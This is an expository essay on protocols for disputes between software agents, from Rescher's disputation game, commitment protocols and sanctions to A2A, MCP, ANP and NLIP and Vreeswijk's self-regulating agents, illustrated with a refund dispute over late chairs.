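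A seller's agent that does reply can avoid outright defeat by denying everything. But it can't force a win that way, because the buyer's agent still holds its claim. The determiner again has to choose the winner. Rescher's determiner would then weigh how plausible the unconceded claims are. The executable version has no such test, so when an opponent is stubborn, the outcome depends much more on the person or program acting as determiner than on the rules about moves.

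### What the computer can work out

Artikis and colleagues wrote the rules in C+, a language for describing actions and their effects, and ran them in a program called the Causal Calculator. It answers three kinds of query:

- A **prediction** query takes a starting state and a record of events, and computes the current state. The answer includes whose turn it is, which moves are proper or permitted, and who is under sanction.
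- A **planning** query takes a starting state and a goal, and searches for sequences of moves that lead from one to the other.
- A **postdiction** query reconstructs earlier states, which helps an agent that joined late or has restarted after a crash.

A program can search for loopholes in the rules by running planning queries. In one test, each disputant had three turns, at most two moves could occur between timeouts, and the rules permitted one untimely move per agent. With these settings, the longest possible run had 21 steps, including timeouts. The program searched for a run in which an agent exceeded this limit on untimely moves and escaped a sanction, and found none. An agent could use the same kind of query to look for a way to win.

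The paper also proves that an outcome is fair exactly when the determiner has no outstanding duty to declare a winner at the end of the dispute. An outcome counts as fair if the dispute is unresolved or if the declared winner is the side that was winning. The proof is short because the duty exists whenever it is the determiner's turn and one side is winning but has not been declared the winner, and these same conditions make the outcome unfair if they hold at the end.

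The result is modest because it counts any decision in an unresolved dispute as fair, even one made by tossing a coin, and because it depends on the determiner doing its duty. Objections can't ensure that the determiner does so. Disputants can use them to block a declaration for the wrong side, but they can't force the determiner to declare for the right one, and if it does nothing, there is no move to object to. Artikis and colleagues suggest barring such a determiner from future disputes or letting the parties bring proceedings against it before another authority.

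The experiments were also very small, with two propositions and almost no logic. Artikis and colleagues found the Causal Calculator too slow to guide agents during a live dispute. For NetBill, Artikis and Sergot switched to another formalism, the Event Calculus. Their implementation computes the current state faster but does not offer planning or proofs. A marketplace that wanted those as well as fast state computation would have needed two versions of its rules, with some assurance that they meant the same thing.

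### Fixing what agents owe instead of what they say next

The disputation procedure controls turns closely, but the commitment protocols developed by Munindar Singh, Pınar Yolum, Amit Chopra and others mainly specify what agents owe each other. A "commitment" here is an action that one agent owes another, whereas in a dialogue game it is a claim on the record. Agents can create, discharge or cancel a commitment, release each other from it, or pass it to someone else. The order of messages can vary as long as agents meet their commitments. For example, a dealer could send replacement armrests before or after the office pays for them without breaking the protocol.

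Flores and Kremer, in *A Principled Modular Approach to Construct Flexible Conversation Protocols*, define a commitment by its debtor, its creditor and the action that satisfies it. Their rules derive the next speaker from what the agents owe. Suppose the buyer's agent wants an offer for ten armrests:

1. The buyer's agent proposes that the seller's agent commit to making an offer. The seller's agent now owes a reply, which can be an acceptance, a rejection or a counterproposal.
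2. The seller's agent accepts. It no longer owes a reply, but it has become the debtor of a commitment to make the offer, with the buyer's agent as creditor. It also has to report the result and propose that the commitment end.
3. The seller's agent sends an offer of €80 and proposes to discharge the commitment. The buyer's agent now owes a reply.
4. The buyer's agent accepts, and the commitment and all the duties attached to it disappear.

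The acceptance in the last step concerns only the duty to make an offer. The office hasn't bought anything yet, and a purchase would need a new commitment. The seller's agent could have combined the second and third steps by accepting the request and sending the offer in one message. A designer doesn't have to list every such shortcut as a separate sequence, because the agents can work out from their commitments which replies are appropriate.

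This freedom makes conversations less predictable. Agents can in theory exchange counterproposals forever, and Flores and Kremer rely on the agents' patience, competence and reasoning to end the exchange. More fundamentally, Artikis and Sergot doubt that commitments alone can specify a protocol for disputes or trade, because the rules must also define who has the power to create a commitment. If the dealer's delivery-tracking program replies "accepted" to a refund request, the protocol must determine whether the dealer now owes €200. That requires a separate rule defining which acceptances are valid, since commitments can only specify what follows from a valid one.

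### Who notices a breach, and what it costs

If the seller's agent accepts the request for an offer and then never sends one, the commitment still stands. Flores and Kremer leave the question of compliance to research on norms, trust, sanctions and reputation. The main weakness of rules that agents can break is that they need someone to notice the breach and a penalty that the offender cares about.

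*Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) describes norm-aware agents, which compare a rule with their own goals, the penalty for breaking it and the likelihood of enforcement. Suppose the dealer is a purely calculating agent that owes a €200 refund, the marketplace notices half of all unpaid refunds, and a fine is the only consequence. A €300 fine costs the dealer €150 on average, so it gains by not paying. The fine would have to exceed €400 for paying the refund to be the better choice. Finding out whether agents built on language models respond to penalties this way requires experiments.

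Fines also fail against an agent with no money. In the NetBill rules, a merchant may send a consumer ten unsolicited quotes and pays a fine for each one after that. A merchant without funds could ignore the fines, so Artikis and Sergot added a rule that suspends a merchant once it has sent 100 unsolicited quotes to any one consumer. A suspended merchant loses its power to issue quotes, and nobody can make a contract with it by accepting one. The sanction works without the merchant's cooperation because the institution granted that power. But a merchant with no money can send almost ninety forbidden quotes to every consumer before being suspended.

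Their sample run shows the strength and limits of such penalties. An agent that was both a consumer and a merchant accepted a quote of 23 for a book, more than it could afford. It tried to resign as a consumer, but the rules don't allow an agent to leave a role with debts outstanding. It then paid only 13. When the deadline passed, it lost its role as a consumer, a harsher penalty than the temporary suspension it would have faced if the original acceptance had been permitted. It was still a merchant, though, and it sold a music file for 40, received a valid payment order and delivered nothing. The system suspended it as a merchant only after this second default. A rule that removed every role after the first default would have prevented the second, at the risk of shutting out an agent for a single mistake.

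Supporters of breakable rules reply that blocking needs a monitor too, since a mediator has to recognise an illegal message before stopping it. Their rules refer only to observable behaviour, as the externalization desideratum requires, so the agents can each work out who has broken which rule or leave this to a trusted third party. In the disputation procedure, the participants do part of the monitoring by raising objections. A system can also use both blocking and breakable rules. NetBill's intermediary may withhold the money if the goods are not as agreed, which protects the consumer whether or not the merchant fears a suspension.

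The reply is persuasive about detecting breaches, at least those that appear in the record, but less so about penalising them. Artikis and Sergot assume for simplicity that the intermediary always does its duty. Kampik and colleagues note that an organisation of agents is passive in itself, so its members have to enforce its norms. Even with reliable enforcement, exclusion matters only to an agent that wants to come back and can't do so under a new name. Conditions of entry can help. In the NetBill example, an agent needs a balance of at least 1,000 to become a consumer, and a further rule can suspend it whenever its balance falls below that. The required balance provides money for fines, but it also keeps out honest agents whose principals have less money.

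## Current agent communication standards and what they provide for disputes

The standards that connect language-model agents in 2026 let one agent find another, assign it a task and collect the result, but they provide very little for handling disagreements about that result. Rescher's disputation procedure, by contrast, specifies when each side may deny a claim and who declares the winner.

### What the standards fix

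A2A (Agent2Agent) is the most widely backed standard for agents that belong to different firms. Google published it in April 2025, the project froze version 1.0 in March 2026, and in August 2026 it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, counts more than 150 supporting organisations and summarises the standard as four objects. An Agent Card is a public file with an agent's name, skills, address and login requirements. A Task is a piece of work with an identifier, a state and a history. A Message carries text, files or structured data, and an Artifact is whatever the task produces. A2A is designed for agents that cannot see each other's model, memory, tools or plans, which makes it a standard for open systems.

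The Model Context Protocol (MCP) links an agent to tools and data sources. The agent has to know a server's address in advance and can then ask what the server offers. *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification Release Candidate* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes the July 2026 version as the largest revision since launch. The core is now stateless, so a server can handle each request without remembering earlier ones, and the login rules follow common web standards more closely. A server now labels each result either *complete* or *input_required*, and in the second case the client repeats its request with the missing information (Model Context Protocol, 2026, change list). Long-running tasks were an experimental part of the November 2025 core. They are now an optional extension, which the project intends to move back into the core once it is stable and widely used (Model Context Protocol, *Tasks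 Extension*).

*A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) describes three layers in the Agent Network Protocol (ANP). The identity layer handles authentication and encryption, the meta-protocol layer lets agents negotiate how they will communicate, and the application layer gives them standard ways to describe themselves.

The newest of the four is the Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP), which the standards body Ecma International adopted in December 2025 as ECMA-430. According to Ecma International's *Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP)* (2025), the protocol is for communication between AI agents, or between a person and an agent, and its core is a message format for text, structured data, binary content and locations. Companion standards cover security profiles and three ways of transporting the messages.

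A2A has no procedure for handling disagreements. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference to the standard's operations and data, lists eleven operations and nine task states. No operation lets an agent contest a result or bring in a third party, and no state means "disputed". The published outlines of MCP, ANP and NLIP don't include such a procedure either. ANP comes closest, because two agents could use its meta-protocol layer to agree on a procedure, but they would have to devise it themselves.

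### One refund request through A2A

Suppose the dealer's agent runs an A2A server and the buyer's agent is the client. The buyer's agent finds the dealer's Agent Card at a standard location on the dealer's website, and the card lists a skill called "order complaints". Listing the skill commits the dealer to very little, because Google Cloud's reference defines a skill as largely descriptive, something the agent is likely to do well. The dealer can sign the card digitally, which helps show who issued it but not whether complaints get a fair hearing.

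When the buyer's agent requests the refund for the late chairs, the seller's agent can either reply with a plain message or open a task. According to A2A's *Life of a Task*, a plain message ends the interaction without creating anything to track. If the seller's agent answers "We do not refund late deliveries" this way, the buyer's agent has no task whose state it can check.

**Submitted.** The server has acknowledged the request. The acknowledgement concedes nothing about the refund.

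**Rejected** means that the seller's agent has decided, at the start or later on, that it can't or won't do the work. The message that accompanies a state is optional, so the agent need not give a reason, as with *refuse* in the five-locution protocol.

In the **working** state, the seller's agent is processing the request. The buyer's agent can ask for updates, keep a connection open or register an address for notifications. But the request has no field for a deadline, and A2A has no state for a task that has run out of time. A seller that never answered would lose the dispute under Rescher's principle that silence implies consent, but under A2A it can leave the task in *working* until the buyer gives up.

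The **input-required** state is the nearest A2A comes to a challenge. The seller's agent asks for the delivery note, and the buyer's agent sends it within the same task. If the buyer's agent thinks the dealer already has the note, it can say so, but only the seller's agent, as the server, can move the task on. The seller's agent could then ask for the order confirmation, and after that for photographs of the chairs, which recreates the endless loop of *challenge* and *justify*. The loop also runs in only one direction, because the buyer's agent can request the dealer's call log in a message but can't put the seller's agent in a state that requires an answer.

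**Authentication required.** The seller's agent needs the buyer's agent to prove its identity or grant access, perhaps to the office's order account. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that the A2A specification explicitly leaves undefined what the permission covers, how long it lasts and how anyone revokes it. The office might think it has given access to one order, while the seller's agent goes on reading the account for months. AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds infrastructure for agents, wants to tie permissions to tasks instead of agents. It has an interest in drawing attention to the gap, since it offers an identity system that fills half of it, and part of the other half is still being designed.

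The server marks a task **completed** when it determines that the task has finished successfully. Suppose the seller's agent attaches a voucher for five per cent and closes the task. The buyer's agent considers the matter unsettled, but the A2A specification bars further messages to a finished task, and the server answers them with an error. The buyer's agent can open a second task that refers to the first, but this goes to the same seller's agent, which can reject it. A2A has no equivalent to the acceptance step in Flores and Kremer's scheme, where a duty ended only when the agent to whom it was owed accepted the result.

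**Failed.** An error has stopped the work. This state would suit a refund that the dealer approved and its bank then turned down.

The buyer's agent can request cancellation, but the specification doesn't guarantee that the request will succeed, and canceling doesn't reverse steps the seller's agent has already taken.

(The ninth state, *unspecified*, means only that the state is unknown.)

The server sets the task's state throughout, and in this dispute the server belongs to one of the parties. The standard doesn't require this, so a marketplace could instead run the server that handles complaints, with both agents as its clients. The marketplace, as a neutral party, would then decide when a complaint was complete, though it would still have to write its own rules of argument.

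A2A is strict about the form of an exchange. Ghumare explains that a server must either send one message and stop, or open a task and report on it until it ends. Version 0.3 tolerated mixtures of the two, but version 1.0 treats them as errors. This is regimentation of the kind that Jones and Sergot described, but it covers only form, so a seller's agent can stall for a month without breaking these rules if its messages are well formed.

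An extension could supply what is missing. Agents can list extensions on their cards and mark them as required, which means a client must understand and comply with them. A trade association could publish a dispute extension with a *contest* message, a deadline and a named arbitrator. The dealer could also write one that suited itself and refuse to deal with any agent that didn't support it. In both cases the rules would be external to the buyer's agent, and who wrote them would matter a great deal.

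### Messages without a stated purpose

FIPA ACL required a sender to label each message with a locution, so a receiver could tell a proposal from a piece of information without interpreting the text. An A2A message has no such label. Google Cloud's reference defines message fields for identifiers, content and the sender's role, which is either "user" or "agent".

Suppose the seller's agent writes, "For delays of this length we can usually do five per cent", and the buyer's agent replies, "That works for us." The first message could be an offer or a description of the seller's policy. If it was an offer, the two agents may have settled the dispute. If messages carried labels, as they did in the older agent languages, the first would be marked *propose* or *inform*, and anyone with the transcript could see which. A researcher used to those languages would see the lack of labels as a step backwards.

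The obvious reply, that language models can infer a message's purpose from its words and context as people do, has considerable merit. Nobody could check whether the conditions attached to FIPA's labels were met, and a fixed list of message types has no place for a message that is part offer and part threat. Inference is probably good enough for ordinary cooperation, where one more question can clear up a misreading.

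Disputes are harder, because each agent infers a message's purpose privately and may have a motive to interpret it in its own favor. Sander and colleagues note that small changes to a prompt can produce entirely different outputs from a language model, so even two honest agents might classify the same sentence differently. A third party who reads the transcript later has to infer the purpose again. A label would settle which act the sender had publicly performed, which is all that the commitment stores of dialogue games require, though it wouldn't prove that the sender was sincere. Agents could label only the messages with consequences, such as offers, acceptances and withdrawals, and leave the rest in plain English. They could put these labels in A2A's metadata or structured data, as long as both sides agree on what the labels mean.

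### A taxonomy of nine protocols

A2A's lack of rules for disagreement seems typical. Sander and colleagues classified nine open-source protocols, including A2A, MCP and ANP, and reported that all of them largely lack privacy safeguards, compliance checks and policy enforcement.

They built the taxonomy in five rounds. In each of the first three, they examined three protocols and identified features that distinguished them. In the last two, they tested more abstract categories. They included only protocols with a working implementation, active maintenance and signs of adoption. They judged adoption by stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. They left out FIPA ACL because it was not designed for language-model agents.

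| Dimension | What it records | Result for the nine protocols |
|---|---|---|
| Counterparty | Whether the agent talks to agents, to tools and data, or to both | Six agents, two tools and data, one both |
| Payload | Whether messages carry structured data, conversation or both | Seven both, two structured data only |
| Interaction state | Whether the protocol keeps track of a session | Seven do, two do not |
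| Discovery | How an agent finds its counterparty | Four by known address, four by central registry, one by several methods |
| Schema flexibility | Whether the form of the exchange is fixed | Two have one form, five offer several, two let agents negotiate new ones |

Agents can negotiate new forms in two protocols, ANP and the Oxford research protocol Agora. Sander and colleagues expect this freedom to require extra text and time, and they predict that agents will use layered protocols, with rigid ones for tools and negotiable ones for long deliberations. They argue this by analogy with computer networks, not from observation.

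One of the dimensions they rejected, which party may start an exchange, matters for disputes. In most of the protocols, either side can send messages once a session is open, but only one side can open it. They dropped the dimension because it distinguished few protocols and because developers could build any of them to let either side open a session. In the chair dispute, for example, the office could run an A2A server too, and the dealer's agent would then have to send requests to it, but a dealer with no complaint of its own has little reason to do so.

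The sample dates from July 2025 and is partly out of date. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), one of the nine protocols in it, merged into A2A the following month, and NLIP was not yet a standard in July. The taxonomy also lists MCP as stateless, which fits the July 2026 version better than earlier ones, whose remote servers often had to store sessions.

### Measured differences between protocols

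Du, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ProtocolBench*, compared A2A, ACP, ANP and Agora by experiment. They kept the language model, the prompts and the agents' workflow the same and swapped only the communication layer, leaving each protocol's own way of retrying and reconnecting in place. There were four scenarios:

- In the document scenario, a planner directed a small team of agents that answered questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants.
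- In the queue scenario, one coordinator distributed 1,000 questions among four workers.
- In the crash scenario, eight agents shared a body of documents, and every two minutes the experimenters shut down three of them for a time.
- In the security scenario, two agents acting as doctors handled ten medical cases while the experimenters probed the connections for weaknesses.

| Protocol | Document tasks answered (average) | Answer quality (1–5) | Mean response time in the queue | Rate of finding answers after a crash, relative to before | Security protections, out of five |
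|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | 9.29 | 2.51 | 9.70 s | 98.85% | 3 |
| ACP | 5.25 | 2.27 | 9.66 s | 92.41% | 3 |
| ANP | 7.28 | 2.14 | 11.36 s | 86.96% | 5 |
| Agora | 6.27 | 2.33 | 13.14 s | 81.29% | 5 |

A2A did best on the document tasks and after crashes, while ANP and Agora offered the most protection. The response times of A2A and ACP differed by no more than the margin of error. ANP and Agora were slower, and their response times varied much more, with ANP's ranging from 0.24 to 50.10 seconds.

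The security and queue results are easier to interpret than the document results. A2A answered 77% more tasks than ACP, which is surprising because the same model did the same work over both. Du and colleagues suggest that A2A's light message format and Agent Cards suit a planner that works in turns, but they report only averages, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to chance. They attribute the slower protocols' delay in the queue to negotiation and session handling on each request. Encoding took at most 34 milliseconds per message, even with 32 workers, which is too little to explain a gap of about 3.5 seconds.

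Du and colleagues also built a router, a program that picks a protocol for each part of a system. Systems using it answered slightly more document tasks than those using A2A alone (9.90 against 9.29). The router also cut recovery time after crashes from 8.00 to 6.55 seconds, but it made response times in the queue more variable. A separate test used 60 written scenarios in which each part of a system had exactly one correct protocol. Given performance data, the router chose the correct protocol for every part in 63% of scenarios, but in only 25% of those with five parts.

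All the agents in these experiments were on the same side, and Du and colleagues say they don't claim to cover adversarial workloads, so the results can't show which protocol would handle the refund best. But they are relevant to rules about time. If a marketplace treated silence as consent, an agent whose protocol recovered badly from a crash could lose a dispute it had never abandoned. Honest agents would also sometimes miss a ten-second deadline under all four protocols, since even ACP, the fastest on average, took about 14 seconds at its slowest.

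### When the dispute reaches the principals

Suppose the seller's agent rejects the second task as well, and the office manager telephones the dealer. The specification lets people take part in long-running tasks, so her agent could have consulted her earlier, while the task was waiting for input. But A2A has no operation for referring a dispute to the principals, and the seller's agent was free to close the task without telling anyone at the dealer's firm.

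The buyer will want to show what the agents wrote, and the task's history is kept on the dealer's server. A client can ask for the most recent messages, but the specification lets the server return fewer than requested. The buyer's agent should therefore store its own copy of every message during the exchange.

Even a complete copy may not convince an outsider. A2A provides for signatures on Agent Cards, but its definitions of messages and artifacts have no field for one. Login identifies the buyer's agent to the dealer's server, but it gives the office nothing to show an arbitrator as proof that the dealer's agent wrote a particular sentence. This matters only if the two firms' logs differ, because each side then has only its own file. Agents could put signatures in the metadata or use a protocol with stronger identity checks, such as ANP. However, Du and colleagues warn that ANP's guarantees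 do not automatically carry over to an A2A link, so a bridge between the two protocols can lose them.

The parties may also disagree about what the agent had authority to accept. Suppose the office manager had told her agent to accept no less than ten per cent, and it accepted five "in full settlement". The agent's successful login shows only that it was allowed to use the dealer's server. Whether it could give up part of her claim depends on what she authorised and what the dealer had reason to believe. Permissions tied to a task, as AGNTCY proposes, could help if they recorded such a limit and the dealer's agent could read it. A permission that covered only access to the order account would not show whether the agent could accept five per cent.

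A2A doesn't determine who then decides the dispute. An Agent Card has fields for the provider, the skills, the security requirements and a link to documentation, but none for the governing law, an arbitrator or a limit on liability. An arbitrator would normally need the consent of both principals, which is easiest to get before anything has gone wrong. The dealer and the office could put an arbitration clause in the contract for the chairs, or a marketplace could make one a condition of joining. If the dealer put its terms only in the linked documentation, the buyer's agent could place the order without opening them, and the principals could then also disagree about whether those terms apply.

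## The case for self-regulation

A2A lets agents argue more or less as they like only because nobody has written rules for disputes. Gerard Vreeswijk, a computer scientist at Utrecht University, deliberately left such rules out of the model he presented in 2005. Its agents regulate their own disputes, including how long they keep asking and when they settle for an answer. He also turned the model into a working program, so there is some evidence of how such agents behave.

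### The trouble with answering at once

Most formal disputes of the time had two players, and each had to reply immediately to the other's last move. *Towards a Test Bed for Multi-Party Dialogues*, by Dignum and Vreeswijk, gives an example in which both players know the same two facts and two rules. One rule supports a claim with strength 0.97, and the other supports its denial with strength 0.91. The claim clearly has the stronger support, but the players take nineteen moves to establish this. Twice, a player disputes a fact, the other asks why, and the first admits that it has no grounds. These detours take six of the nineteen moves and happen because the protocol makes the players finish each line of argument before starting another, which people rarely do in an informal dispute.

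Dignum and Vreeswijk modelled their alternative on internet newsgroups. Agents post questions and answers on a shared forum and can return to old messages whenever they like. But the three agents still took turns for seven rounds, in an order that neither they nor the user could change.

Vreeswijk and Hulstijn (2004) loosened the rules further in *A free-format dialogue protocol for multi-party inquiry*. In their simplest case, one expert asks nature questions and receives observations as answers. Questions and observations can come in any order, and nature need not respond. If an observation contradicts what the expert already knows, the expert ignores it and the question stays open. Vreeswijk and Hulstijn wondered whether something this loose was still a protocol.

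Their version for several agents went back to fixed rounds. In the sample run, a reader asks the chemists Lavoisier and Priestley why burning gives off heat and light. Lavoisier explains it with oxygen and Priestley with phlogiston, a substance that many chemists once thought burning bodies released. Each gives three reasons. The reader questions each chemist's first reason, and both reply that it is a hypothesis of their theory. The reader then thanks them, and the dialogue ends.

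Nobody in the dialogue notices that the two theories are rivals, because the agents' knowledge doesn't include this fact. The reader has received answers, but the disagreement remains unresolved.

### Agents around a table

*Liberalizing Protocols for Argumentation in Multi-agent Systems* (Vreeswijk, 2006) also removes the rounds. Vreeswijk wanted a model with just enough detail to run. The agents communicate through a "table", a public store that accepts messages and returns those posted between any two points in time. It does not assign turns or reject messages. At the start of a run, the programmer gives each agent some propositions, and the only task on each agent's agenda is to listen. The run ends when no agent has done anything for a set period.

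Each agent has a belief base containing facts and rules. Every entry has a degree of belief between 0 and 1 and can also record how important the proposition is and which agents have claimed or questioned it. Agents can argue about rules as well as facts. For example, the seller's agent could attack the buyer's rule, rather than the delivery date, with a rule that late deliveries don't earn a refund if the buyer changed the address. A second store holds procedural information, such as which message to read next, and the agent cannot inspect or discuss it.

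The third part is the agenda, a queue of actions in order of priority. Agents with an older design repeatedly listened, evaluated what they had heard, and spoke. Vreeswijk's agents carry out whichever action is at the top of the queue, which often adds new actions. For example, reading a question can lead to a search for an answer, and the search can lead to a message. There are about forty-five kinds of action, and they all share the agent's time.

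Listening starts with a priority of −5, so it rarely goes ahead of anything urgent. Waiting actions gain priority as new ones join the queue, so every action eventually gets its turn. If they gain one point with each addition, then after nine additions listening has a priority of 4 and goes ahead of a newly added query with a priority of 3. A busy agent is therefore slow to read its messages.

The programmer can make agents think more and talk less, or the reverse. Vreeswijk considers both extremes undesirable. He also notes that an agent that delays updating its beliefs may, in good faith, tell the others something that a message it has already received shows to be wrong.

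When an agent reads a question about a proposition, it looks first for the proposition itself, then for rules that support it, and then for the denial and rules that support the denial. It posts the first item that no agent has posted, puts the question back on its agenda and later looks for the next item. When it has nothing left, it says so. An agent therefore volunteers evidence against a claim as well as for it. Parsons and colleagues wanted to change their protocols to compel this kind of disclosure, whereas Vreeswijk builds it into the agents.

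The agents have slightly less freedom than the general description suggests. They decide whether and when to ask a question, but they do not yet choose whom to ask. Messages have a field for an addressee, but the working model uses only open questions, which anyone may answer.

### Alice, Bob and Charles

The published run uses only letters, but the chairs example can illustrate it. Bob acts for the office and wants to know whether the dealer owes a refund (C). He believes to degree 0.9 that the lorry left late (A). Alice acts for the dealer and has a rule of strength 0.8 that the refund is due if the warehouse was at fault (B). Charles acts for the haulier and has a rule of strength 0.7 that the warehouse was at fault if the lorry left late. No single agent can infer C from A.

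1. Bob searches his own beliefs, finds nothing about C and asks the table why C would hold.
2. Alice answers that C follows from B.
3. Bob has no support for B either, so he asks about that.
4. Charles answers that B follows from A.
5. Bob already believes A, so he says "Ok" and the discussion ends.

To work out how well supported a conclusion is, an agent uses this formula:

support(p) = max{ belief(p), min{ belief(r), s × min{ support(p₁), …, support(pₙ) } } }

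Here r is a rule of strength s with premises p₁, …, pₙ and conclusion p. The agent multiplies the support for its weakest premise by s. The result can't be higher than the agent's belief in r. If the agent's direct belief in p is greater, it uses that instead.

Vreeswijk doesn't print the support values for this run, but we can calculate them. If Bob fully believes both rules, B's support is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 and C's is 0.8 × 0.63 = 0.504. If Bob believed Charles's rule only to degree 0.5, B's support would drop to 0.5 and C's to 0.4.

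On these figures, Bob stops with a claim that is barely more than half supported (0.504). He stops because he can trace the claim back to something he already believes, not because its support has passed a test. An office manager might want to know why he stopped before she sends the dealer an invoice.

Vreeswijk calls the formula overly simplistic. An agent using it computes support for a claim and for its denial separately, and neither figure lowers the other. This matters in disputes, because an agent with two equally convincing call logs could give 0.9 to both "the office agreed to 9 June" and "the office never agreed".

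### When an agent decides to ask

The conflict between such figures is what prompts an agent to ask:

urgency(p) = importance(p) × support(p) × support(not-p)

Importance defaults to 1. The agent first searches its own beliefs, and if the urgency is still above 0.8, it asks a question. (The pseudocode uses "at least 0.8".) For the two call logs, the urgency is 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the agent asks. If it trusted each log only to degree 0.85, the urgency would be about 0.72 and it would not ask. Raising the importance to 5 would lower the required support to about 0.4 on each side.

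An agent with no evidence either way gets 1 × 0 × 0 = 0, and greater importance doesn't change that. The formula therefore detects conflicting evidence but not ignorance, and on its own it would never make an agent ask about something it knows nothing about. An agent with evidence on only one side also gets zero. This is the usual position at the start of a dispute, when the buyer's agent has one log and the seller's agent has the other, so each is sure of its case and has no reason to ask.

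The published run avoids the problem because Vreeswijk switched off automatic inquiry, to keep the example short, and told Bob to ask about C. Bob's question about B came from a separate routine, which checks the premises of any rule the agent receives. The run therefore shows agents following up an answer by themselves, but not deciding by themselves that an issue needs discussion.

To cover ignorance, an agent could instead multiply importance by 1 − |support(p) − support(not-p)|, which is high both when the evidence is balanced and when there is none. But with the default importance, the agent would want to ask about everything it had never heard of. Someone would have to set each proposition's importance carefully, and Vreeswijk's model takes importance as an input.

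### What happened in the experiments

Every discussion in Vreeswijk's test runs ended, and the agents reached conclusions on the facts available to them in a reasonable number of turns. He gave no proofs equivalent to those that Parsons and colleagues gave for their fixed protocols.

The records of the runs were extremely long, even when the input was trivial. The printed summary alone of the run with Alice, Bob and Charles lists 27 internal steps for five messages, and that example has no conflicting evidence. With slightly richer input, Vreeswijk could no longer see the structure of the dialogue in the output. He could not estimate the number of actions from the size of the input, whereas the fixed protocols have a maximum length.

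He also had trouble following what the agents were doing. The program wrote everything to a single log, with a colour for each agent and darker shades for internal steps, but he found this unsatisfactory for small examples. Tools that intercept messages would have only partly solved the problem, because most of the activity happened inside the agents before and after each message.

Vreeswijk also could not guarantee that the outcomes were right. *Relating Protocols for Dynamic Dispute with Logics for Defeasible Argumentation* (Prakken, 2001) defines two standards for this. A protocol is sound if a proponent who wins has an argument that is defensible given what the parties have said. It is fair if a side whose argument has become defensible can go on to win, as long as nobody adds new information. Prakken proved that his own flexible protocol meets both standards, but according to Vreeswijk,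 the proof holds only for agents that see every logical consequence of their beliefs, say everything they know and process everything they hear. Vreeswijk dropped those assumptions to make his agents more realistic, so he could no longer guarantee soundness or fairness.

### Why the discussions ended

Vreeswijk explains that the number of possible questions and answers is limited. Suppose the agents hold twenty facts and rules between them. Every answer is one of those twenty items, and no agent posts an item that has already been posted, so there can be at most twenty answers. Follow-up questions come from new answers, so they run out too. The number of agents is also fixed, and the discussion ends once none of them has anything left to say.

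The same explanation appears almost word for word in the paper by Vreeswijk and Hulstijn. It mattered little there because the program stopped after a fixed number of rounds anyway, but the later model depends on it entirely.

The argument is good if three conditions hold. First, the stock of answers has to be finite, so no new information may arrive during the run. If the haulier's tracking system posted a new position every minute, the agents might never finish. Second, the agents have to be honest, because an agent that makes things up can always produce another answer. Third, they have to stop repeating questions. Vreeswijk's published inquiry routine has no check for this, so repeated questions could keep the dialogue going without bringing any new answers.

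Vreeswijk also assumes that agents are credulous, meaning that they believe what others tell them. This assumption matters more for reaching agreement than for ensuring that the discussion ends. A suspicious agent would hear the same finite list of answers and then fall silent, still unconvinced, so the discussion would end with the dispute unresolved.

Vreeswijk thought it would not be difficult to extend the model to agents that lie or doubt, but he did not try, and this seems optimistic. The published run works partly because Alice has nothing to lose, whereas the dealer's agent has money at stake. If that agent can choose what to disclose, it has good reason to withhold its rule about the warehouse, and Bob would then get no answer to his first question.

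### Where fixed rules run out

A rule-writer can't handle some situations well in advance. These situations give a stronger argument for self-regulation than the experiments, which are small.

Jennings (2000), in *On Agent-Based Software Engineering*, argued that agents must be able to decide the nature and scope of their interactions as they go, and to start or answer exchanges that nobody planned when designing them. Suppose that during the refund dispute, the manufacturer recalls the chairs because the armrests can snap. The recall matters far more than eight days' delay, but the five-locution protocol gives neither agent a way to bring it up mid-dialogue. A self-regulating agent could raise the recall at once and leave the refund for later.

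Prakken's results give this argument some support. He found that some protocols that work perfectly when the information is fixed are no longer sound or fair once the parties can add or withdraw information. But he responded by designing a better protocol, so his results favour flexible rules more than no rules. Some discussions are also routine enough for a set format. In *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (2025), three medical experts discuss a diagnosis in a semi-structured meeting of the kind held in oncology, and they know its objectives and format beforehand. A set format would probably also suit a marketplace that handles thousands of late deliveries, at least until something less routine happens, such as a recall.

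Reasoning time is also limited. A protocol that requires an immediate reply assumes that the agent can find its best argument before its turn comes, and the complexity results of Parsons and colleagues suggest that it often can't. An agent that manages its own agenda can post what it has found so far, keep searching and come back with something better. It can also divide its time between disputes, which a protocol for a single dispute can't do. A dealer's agent with three hundred open complaints could work on the ones worth €2,000 before the ones worth €20. But customers with small complaints may wait a long time and can't tell whether the agent is thinking or stalling.

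Self-regulation helps most when there are many parties. In a dispute between two agents, it is obvious who speaks next. With fifty, a designer could make them speak in a fixed order, but most of them would have nothing to say. If Bob, Alice and Charles were among fifty agents and Bob spoke first, their five messages would take 101 turns, and in the other 96 an agent would pass. Under self-regulation, agents with nothing to add can stay quiet. Vreeswijk's own routine for handling questions loses some of this advantage, because it makes an agent that has no answer say so.

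Dignum and Vreeswijk list other problems besides the order of speakers. If a persuasion dialogue has many listeners, a designer has to decide whether it succeeds when all of them are convinced, when most are, or when only those the speaker addressed are. Agents may join late or leave early, which makes it unclear whose agreement counts. Even the ban on repetition becomes doubtful, since a third agent that repeats an argument may be corroborating it.

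Letting the agents run the discussion doesn't remove these problems. In Vreeswijk's model, an agent will not post a fact that another agent has already posted. This rule helps the discussion end, but it also excludes corroborating evidence. If the haulier and a neighbour both saw the lorry arrive on 9 June, only one of them would say so.

### Is the agenda a protocol in disguise?

A sceptic might object that Vreeswijk's agents don't regulate themselves, because a programmer chose the priorities, the threshold of 0.8 and the order in which agents look for answers. On this view, the designer has just moved the rules from an external protocol into each agent.

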